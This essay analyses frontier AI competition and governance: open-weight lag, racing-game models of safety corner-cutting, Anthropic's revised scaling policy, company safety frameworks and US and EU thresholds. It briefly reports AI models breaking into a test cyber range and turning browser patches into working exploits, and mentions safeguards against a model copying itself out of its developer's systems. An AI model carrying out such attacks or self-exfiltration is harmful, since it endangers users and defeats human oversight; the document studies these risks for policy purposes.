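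Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in its configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

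Haigh also estimated the open-weight lag at four to six months and expected open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. In July, a follower could do what only the leaders could do in April, and by December the leaders could do something harder, which matches the pattern Pilz, Heim and Brown described.

### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that computing costs fall too fast for anyone to stop capabilities from spreading, since a task that needs a world-class cluster may run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. She also criticises people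 who accept this and conclude that nothing needs doing. If AI that could cause a catastrophe is going to spread, society needs some other protection.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend also reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

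An industry is exposed when the buffer before attackers get a capability is shorter than the time defenders need to prepare. If the industry needs ten months to protect itself and attackers get the capability after five, it will be exposed for five months. Cutting the preparation time by two months shortens the exposure as much as delaying the spread by two months.

Buffers also show how several developers can do serious harm together while each makes little difference. Suppose a leader demonstrates a new kind of cyberattack, and defenders need 40 weeks to prepare for it. Ten followers could each publish an open-weight model with the same ability, one every two weeks from week 20 to week 38. An eleventh will publish one in week 40 whatever the others do. If they all publish as soon as they can, attackers have 20 weeks before the defences are ready. The first follower can say that waiting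 would have gained only two weeks, because the second would have released its model then. The other nine can say that the capability was already available. All ten are right, but if all ten had waited until week 40, the defenders would have been ready in time.

A buffer helps defenders only if they know it has begun. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the biggest spenders have a particular responsibility to test their models for dangerous abilities and share what they find, because they tend to discover such abilities first. If a leader keeps a discovery secret, others lose time they could have used to prepare. If someone steals the leader's model weights on the first day, there may be no buffer.

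How much a few months' delay helps depends on the threat. Haigh advised organisations to fix security flaws within hours instead of days, which a well-run company can learn to do in less than six months. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine could take much longer than the current lag. Even quick fixes can create new dangers, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

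### Behind the frontier and still dangerous

GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the best closed models in cyber ability when it did this. If it helped someone break into a Firefox user's computer, the existence of a better model would not make that user any safer. Followers can therefore be dangerous in absolute terms, and they become more so as the whole field advances, even if they never catch up.

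The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats this possibility inconsistently. It recommends less scrutiny for models that trail the closed frontier because it considers the added risk from reproducing widely available abilities minimal. It recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for models ahead of the frontier and standard tests for models level with it. For models well below the frontier, it considers simplified testing and self-governance by industry and the open-source community enough. Concordia AI and Z.AI do not define "well below", and Z.AI has an interest in where that threshold is set because it makes the GLM models.

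Other parts of the framework are stricter. It sets "red lines", outcomes that no release may risk, and requires a developer to suspend the release of any model that crosses one, however far behind the frontier the model is. It also recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because attackers can modify it and nobody can monitor them. But if a trailing model gets only simplified tests, its developer may not notice that it has crossed a red line. A safer rule would set how thoroughly a model is tested by what it might be able to do, regardless of what its rivals can do.

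The comparison with closed models can also mislead because attackers and researchers don't have the same access. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on. Suppose a closed model succeeds at an attack 60% of the time without safeguards, but only 2% of the time for attackers who have to get past them. An open-weight model that succeeds 10% of the time looks well below the frontier, yet it makes those attackers five times as likely to succeed.

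Under the framework, whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on society's defences when the developer releases it. A model that would be too dangerous in April might be acceptable in December if defenders had strengthened them enough by then. This is a better justification for releasing a trailing model than the existence of similar ones, because it concerns whether people would come to harm. But Concordia AI and Z.AI leave this assessment to a "holistic judgment" and give no way of measuring whether defences have improved enough.

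The framework excludes loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does. That reasoning only compares two ways of releasing the same model. Another poorly contained model could add to the total risk whether its release is open or proprietary.

Concordia AI and Z.AI warn about risk creep and ask developers to review periodically whether the release threshold should change. Such a review could stop the next release but could not undo earlier ones.

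## Do followers push the leaders to take more risk?

A developer that is ahead can use its lead to make a model safer before anyone else has one like it. Suppose a leader is eight months ahead and needs six months to test a new model and build safeguards for it. It can finish the work and still release first. If a new competitor appears that is only three months behind, the leader has to choose between finishing the work and staying ahead. If the leader hurries, the total risk rises, even if the competitor never has an accident or leaves a model unprotected. An assessment of only the competitor's models would miss that increase.

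### A game about cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple mathematical game. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the game has these parts:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
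- **The winner** is the team with the highest score, c − s, because precautions slow a team down. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. The cut also has a cost. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

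s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

chance of disaster = 1 − s

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The teams in the larger race are just as hostile and skilled as those in the smaller one. But each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous, while a little extra speed is worth no less than in the smaller race.

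Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

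The percentages describe an invented game and are not estimates of real danger, but the direction of each effect is informative. Lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous, while adding teams usually does. The one exception is that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

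The race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other parameters. Knowing everyone's is safer for two teams with e = 0.5 in the table, but if µ is 2 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when teams know everyone's capability and 33% when they know only their own.

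### How a losing team raises the risk

When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but the second team determines how safely it does so. Call the difference in their capabilities Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is roughly what winning would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to overtake once the two are equal:

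leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the next team's is 0.5. The lead is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a newcomer with a capability of 0.8 joins, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The newcomer's arrival adds 30 percentage points, even though the direct risk from its work is zero because it never builds a powerful AI.

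If a second newcomer arrives with a capability of 0.78, the chance of disaster stays at 90%. The first newcomer can now correctly say that withdrawing would lower that chance by only two points, to 88%, and the second can say that its own withdrawal would make no difference. If both withdrew, the chance would fall by 30 points, to 60%. Pressure on a leader can therefore be overdetermined, just as misuse can.

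A follower has no such effect if two leaders are already level. In this game, the winner then takes no precautions, so a third team cannot reduce them further.

### Limits of the game

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a developer down. Some real precautions cause little delay, and a good reputation for safety can help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which, unlike in the game, competition encourages precautions. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

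In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the example is more powerful from the front. Neither measures how strong the upward pull is compared with the downward one.

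The game also has a single winner, and only the winner's safety matters. This leaves out the direct risk from followers. Real developers that come second still release their models, which can cause accidents or help attackers. The prize in the game may also be too large, since coming first might be worth only a few months of extra sales. A smaller prize would give the teams less reason to take risks.

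Another simplification is that teams cut corners only because of enmity, though distrust can have the same effect. Suppose a leader with a capability of 0.9 has no enmity and would be happy for its rival to succeed. The rival has a capability of 0.8 and a fixed safety level of 0.2, so its score is 0.6. If the leader takes every precaution, it loses and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it cuts its own safety to just under 0.3, it wins and the chance of disaster is a little over 70%. Cutting safety is then the better choice, although the world would be far safer if the rival were careful too.

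This reasoning depends on the leader being right about the rival. If the rival's safety level is really 0.5, its score is only 0.3, and the leader could have won with a safety level of almost 0.6. Even losing would have been safer than winning with a safety level of 0.3, because the chance of disaster would have been 50% instead of 70%.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic gave much the same reason when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that commitment, and Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July.

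Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". The total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to improve its safeguards and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found that no company explicitly named competition as a reason in its framework, but Anthropic now does.

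Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy is therefore good evidence that a leading developer expects pressure from less careful ones and changed its rules because of this, but not that a less careful developer had already forced Anthropic to weaken a safeguard.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of its four capability thresholds show the difference:

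| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and recommend ways to detect and respond to threats | Protection that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat |
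| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports | A strong argument that neither state-backed attackers, company insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, though it doesn't guarantee it, and does not say the same about the other two. For AI that automates research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot promise any particular level of safety on its own. Its recommendations therefore exceed its promises most where it thinks the danger is greatest.

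Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded because of the competitor clause, which Anthropic had widened in 2024. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to begin with strict future requirements and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now begins with less demanding requirements and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

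The starting point matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing. That uncertainty would have left the strict requirements in place under the old policy, but it leaves the weaker ones in place under the new policy. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

### What a careless follower can switch off

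An appendix to the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

1. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its own work as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
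2. If there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. It will delay its work until it can.
3. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

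The first promise works like the game with public capabilities, because the length of the lead limits the time available for safety. Suppose Anthropic needs ten months to make its case. With a twelve-month lead it can finish, but if a follower cuts the lead to four months, the promise may lapse first. Anthropic does not specify how long a "significant" lead is.

The second promise is more fragile. Suppose four competitors are about to reach the threshold and three of them have excellent safeguards. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic is not in the lead. If the fourth competitor cannot show that it is safe, the second does not apply either, so one careless follower is enough to release Anthropic from both. A careful but secretive follower would have the same effect, since the promise requires strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which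 situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

This suggests a use for information about competitors' safeguards, which Armstrong and colleagues did not model. In their game, the teams learn about one another's capability, which usually makes them less careful. Under Anthropic's second promise, learning that competitors have good safeguards would commit the company to being more careful.

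### Who has to approve a marginal-risk argument

Anthropic also has rules for using marginal risk to justify going ahead. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the absolute risk from its models after safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds relatively little to the total.

If Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high, and defends its decision partly by saying that it adds little to that risk, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

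The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some directors, must also explicitly approve it if the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision, but Anthropic does not define "major".

These rules are stricter than the earlier competitor clauses, most of which required neither a public statement nor anyone else's agreement. The public would learn that Anthropic considered the total risk high, and its executives could not rely mainly on marginal risk without persuading people above them. But nobody outside Anthropic's governance would have to agree. Anthropic must get an outside review only when it removes important information from a report on a highly capable model, although the Trust can ask for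 a review at other times.

Anthropic's definition of the argument compares its own risk with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but Anthropic may be able to avoid some of those risks, because competitors react to what it does. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose a new Anthropic model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and its release leads three competitors to skip tests, each adding another 0.2 points. The marginal risk of the release is 0.7 points, but an assessor who treated the competitors' behaviour as fixed would count only 0.1.

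### Karnofsky's defence and a mixed verdict

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it by arguing that the old policy had created bad incentives. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to add extremely expensive safeguards or stop, which gave it a reason to conclude that the threshold was still some way off. Karnofsky thinks the company can describe risks more honestly if its conclusions do not automatically halt its work. He also argues that the strongest security against theft by states is not currently achievable, so promising to have it in time would amount to promising to pause.

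He argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He believes a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

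Karnofsky knows the industry well, but he works for a company that benefits from more freedom, and his forecast of how competitors would react is hard to check. The argument also depends on a careful developer staying careful while it keeps up. If it has to match the pace of the least careful company to stay in front, it may lose most of the extra caution that made its lead worth having.

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, a research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and they doubt that Anthropic would ever have kept its promise to pause. They think the old competitor clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it added little risk even when this was untrue. They prefer an open change of policy to a promise the company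 would not keep. They welcome the Risk Reports, especially because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Williams and Freund's main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, and a report that called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would not cause the same reaction. They also worry about other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Those companies could copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports, in which case a leader would be lowering its followers' safety standards.

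They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. This seems right, because a developer that says it cannot be safe alone has a particularly strong reason to want rules that bind everyone.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic slowed down even though it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. On 30 November 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, postponed the full internal use of one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said no safety incident had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if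 progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was moving technical staff to safety work during the extra six weeks and setting up new systems to protect its model weights. Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, so it had new shareholders to satisfy.

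OpenAI had paused some frontier training in August after the Hugging Face breach, so it was reacting to a failure of its own.

In the game with public capabilities, two evenly matched teams would take no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, yet both gave up time in 2026, so competition between near-equals is evidently less overpowering than the game implies. But governments and the public were also putting pressure on the companies after the summer's incidents, which gave them more to lose from carelessness. Their restraint therefore cannot show how they would behave without that pressure.

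It shows even less about followers. AISI estimated in July that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind. A follower that far behind could not overtake Anthropic during a six-week delay, though equals such as OpenAI or Google might, so Anthropic mainly risked losing its position to them.

A better test would be a case where a follower suddenly caught up while the competition among the leaders stayed the same. The closest example is Kimi K3, which in July completed a simulated attack that only leading closed models had completed before. OpenAI and Anthropic did not visibly loosen their safeguards afterwards, and their public announcements became stricter. However, the hacking incidents came to light in the same months and could have hidden any effect of Kimi K3. A company under pressure might also shorten its tests without telling anyone.

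Amodei uses followers as an argument against stopping AI development, but not against slowing it down. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In thezvi's summary, Amodei says the lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and wishes Amodei would say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

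If Amodei is right, followers have little influence on how fast the leaders move today, because the leaders are already racing one another. Followers would matter much more if the leaders agreed to slow down together. The leaders would then be in the same position as the single leader in the game, and their lead over the next developer would limit how long they could wait. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing policy proposals on the pace of development.

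Followers are four to seven months behind, so a joint delay of six weeks by the leaders would use up between a fifth and a third of the lead if the followers kept moving at full speed. But followers that depend on distillation or on the leaders' published research would probably slow down too.

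## Should smaller or trailing developers have lighter duties?

Leading developers that slow down to test their models will want to know whether the developers behind them must run the same tests, and often they don't have to. Three US states require much less of AI companies with low revenue, the European Union makes allowances for small firms, and some companies have published much thinner safety frameworks than the leaders have. The usual justification is *proportionality*, the principle that a developer's duties should match the risk it poses and the burden it can bear. But these two don't always go together, because a start-up with thirty employees may have a dangerous model and a giant company may have a harmless one.

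### The case for lighter duties

Weaker models can usually do less harm, and testing them thoroughly would take up the time of scarce experts. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests that evaluators should have qualifications such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, and considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If hundreds of weak models had to be tested this way, evaluators would have less time for the few that could help someone build a weapon.

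Many safety costs are also fixed. Companies that sign the code must protect their models from several kinds of attacker, including groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Those attackers are just as capable when their target is a start-up. Suppose this protection, plus testing and reporting, costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and one with $50 million would spend 10%.

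Costs like these could drive small developers out of business or force them to sell themselves to larger ones. A few companies would then control a very powerful technology. The EU's code lists concentration of power as an example of a risk that developers should consider. Customers would have fewer alternatives if one of those companies became careless, and a newcomer with a safer way of building AI might never get to try it.

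The seriousness of the burden is unclear. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" when it passed Senate Bill 53, but the bill's findings contain no estimate of the costs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The effect of entrenchment on safety is also uncertain. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing game, fewer teams usually meant more caution, so a market with few developers could be less competitive and still have fewer accidents.

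### Thinner safety frameworks

Some developers already give themselves lighter duties. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checks which of nine elements appeared in each of the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Six of the frameworks belong to the large companies whose competitor clauses an earlier section described, and the other six belong to Elon Musk's xAI, the chip-maker NVIDIA, the Canadian company Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver, the coding start-up Magic, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

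| Developer | Elements present, out of nine | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; testing that brings out a model's full abilities |
| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; testing of full abilities; a schedule for tests |
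| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; testing of full abilities; a schedule for tests |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; protection of model weights; conditions for halting development; testing of full abilities |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting development or deployment; testing of full abilities; a schedule for tests |

Cohere's framework focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. That could be a sensible choice for a company whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. But the framework has no capability thresholds or testing schedule, so readers cannot tell from it when Cohere's models have become capable enough to cause one. NVIDIA's framework, by contrast, covers weapons and cyberattacks, and rates a model by its capabilities, its intended use and how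 independently it can act. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which outsiders can check more easily than a company's general judgement. However, its framework describes them as measures the company "may utilize".

Company size does not explain these differences. NVIDIA, one of the most valuable companies in the world, has five of the nine elements, while the much smaller G42 has all nine.

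A count of elements shows only whether a topic appears in a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed assessment for the research organisation SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

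The scores measure which commitments a company has written down, not how good those commitments are or whether the company keeps them, and the scoring involved some subjective judgement. Stelling and colleagues applied the same criteria to every company, however dangerous its models were, so Cohere's 8% doesn't mean its models are four times as risky as Anthropic's. If duties should match risk, a company with weak models ought to score lower than one with powerful models.

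The detailed results are harder to defend on grounds of cost. The largest gap between the median company and the best practice was in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practice added up to 75%. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Small firms might reasonably ask for help defending a model against professional hackers, but appointing a risk officer is cheap by comparison, and they can probably afford it.

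Even the best practice in risk analysis added up to only 28%, so giving followers lighter duties than the leaders would lower a standard that is already low.

### Who falls below the legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" (severe and widespread risk from the most advanced capabilities) if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice concerns only the few companies that provide such models. Other providers of general-purpose models still have documentation and copyright duties.

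California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including any the developer uses to fine-tune an existing model. Every developer above it must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and publish summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers are exempt from these additional duties even if they have trained an equally capable model.

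The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models, as an analysis on JD Supra explains. Amendments replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed them in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Under the amended test, a start-up with no customers is not a large developer even if it spends $1 billion of its investors' money on training a frontier model, though it would have been one under the first version.

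Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses both of California's thresholds, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that only Illinois, of the three states, requires annual independent audits. The audits begin in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. They cover only large developers, so a small company with a dangerous model is exempt from the strongest outside check in any of the three laws.

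### What the thresholds miss

California's governor asked a group of experts for advice before the legislature passed SB 53. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended that lawmakers design each threshold to fit the policy's goal. They called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and wanted lawmakers to be able to change the metric as well as the cutoff.

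Thresholds based on a developer's size are a poor way to find dangerous models. A company's revenue helps indicate whether it can afford an audit, but reveals very little about what its model could do. Revenue is an especially poor guide to open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it while millions of people use it. New York's legislature wrote in the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and California's legislature used nearly the same words. Yet both states use revenue to determine which developers must explain publicly how they will take that care.

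Training compute is a better guide to capability, but it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous capability first requires 2 × 10^26 operations, and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. A developer could reach it with 6.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, below California's threshold, and with 7.4 × 10^24 after three years, below the EU's threshold too. A trailing developer that trains on the outputs of a leading developer's model might reach it sooner. The original RAISE Act covered models made this way if the computing cost more than $5 million, but California's law has no explicit provision for them.

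A fixed compute threshold can also catch too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to five to fifteen companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it, consider capabilities as well, or let companies quickly show that their models do not belong in the category.

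Their proposal would spare many harmless models, but it depends on defining danger relative to other models. They read the AI Act as limiting systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model could therefore stop counting as a systemic risk because others had overtaken it, even though it could still do everything it did before. GLM-5.3, which produced the working attacks on Firefox, was already well behind the leading models.

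In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. The law also requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the review is meant to keep them focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers. It could easily lead to higher thresholds just as trailing models become dangerous.

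SB 53 is stricter about one comparison with other models. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form only if they can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model the law regulates. For such information, the law sets a pre-AI baseline, so a developer cannot excuse its chatbot's instructions for making a weapon by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones.

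### What the EU's code allows

The EU's code reduces paperwork for small companies that sign it without letting them impose more danger on the public. They can give less detail in their reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They can also make one board member, instead of a committee, responsible for overseeing risk, and can ask the office for help arranging outside evaluations. They still have to assess severe risks and may proceed only if they judge those risks acceptable.

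A different kind of relief depends on the model. A company of any size can skip outside evaluations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have gone through a full risk assessment, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must also meet three conditions:

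- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause severe harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. It will always have this for its own models but rarely for a competitor's, so the rule is most useful to a company releasing a new version of a model it has already tested.

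This comparison is better than the one in most competitor clauses, because a model cannot qualify just by being no worse than a dangerous rival. But it has two weaknesses. First, the code allows minor increases in capability and does not make clear whether a model that has received this relief can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of minor increases could add up to a large one. Second, if a reference model turns out to be unsafe, a company that relied on it has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped.

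The code also exempts a model from all its security requirements if the model is strictly less capable than at least one open-weight model. As with Google DeepMind's clause, the reasoning works for theft. But the requirements also include measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, and checks that nobody has tampered with its training data. The existence of a stronger open-weight model does not prevent either problem.

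The exemption also widens whenever somebody publishes the weights of a more capable model, because every signatory with a weaker model can then drop these protections immediately.

### A leader and eight followers

An invented example shows how lighter duties for followers could affect the total. Suppose the leader's model would cause 100 serious incidents a year without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 95% of them, leaving five. Eight followers each have a model that would cause 30 a year without safeguards. They have lighter duties, and their safeguards stop only half of the incidents, so each follower's model causes 15 a year, and the eight together cause 120.

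Each follower's model is less than a third as hazardous as the leader's, but it causes three times as many incidents. If the incidents are separate, as accidents affecting different users would be, the followers cause 120 in total. If they are attacks, and attackers can use any follower's model equally well, the followers are substitutes and the total is 15. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions.

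| Case | Incidents from the leader | From the followers, if incidents add up | From the followers, if they are substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5 | 120 | 15 |
| All eight followers' safeguards stop 80% | 5 | 48 | 6 |
| Seven followers' safeguards stop 80%, and one's still stop half | 5 | 57 | 15 |
| The leader's safeguards stop only 80% | 20 | 120 | 15 |
| Each follower's hazard is 1 instead of 30 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |

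If incidents add up, the followers cause more of them than the leader does, even if the leader has no safeguards (120 incidents to the leader's 100). If the followers are substitutes, the leader causes more incidents than they do when its safeguards stop less than 85% of the incidents it would otherwise cause.

The followers' hazard matters in both cases. If it were below 1.25, together they would cause fewer incidents than the leader even if the incidents added up. This could well be true of a new ability that only the leader's model has, such as automating AI research. The number of users matters too, at least for accidents. If each follower had a fiftieth of the users assumed for a hazard of 30, its hazard would be 0.6, and all eight together would cause 2.4 incidents a year.

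With the original figures, a regulator would prevent far more incidents by improving the followers' safeguards than the leader's. Raising all the followers' safeguards from 50% to 80% would prevent 72 incidents a year if incidents add up, while raising the leader's from 95% to 99% would prevent four.

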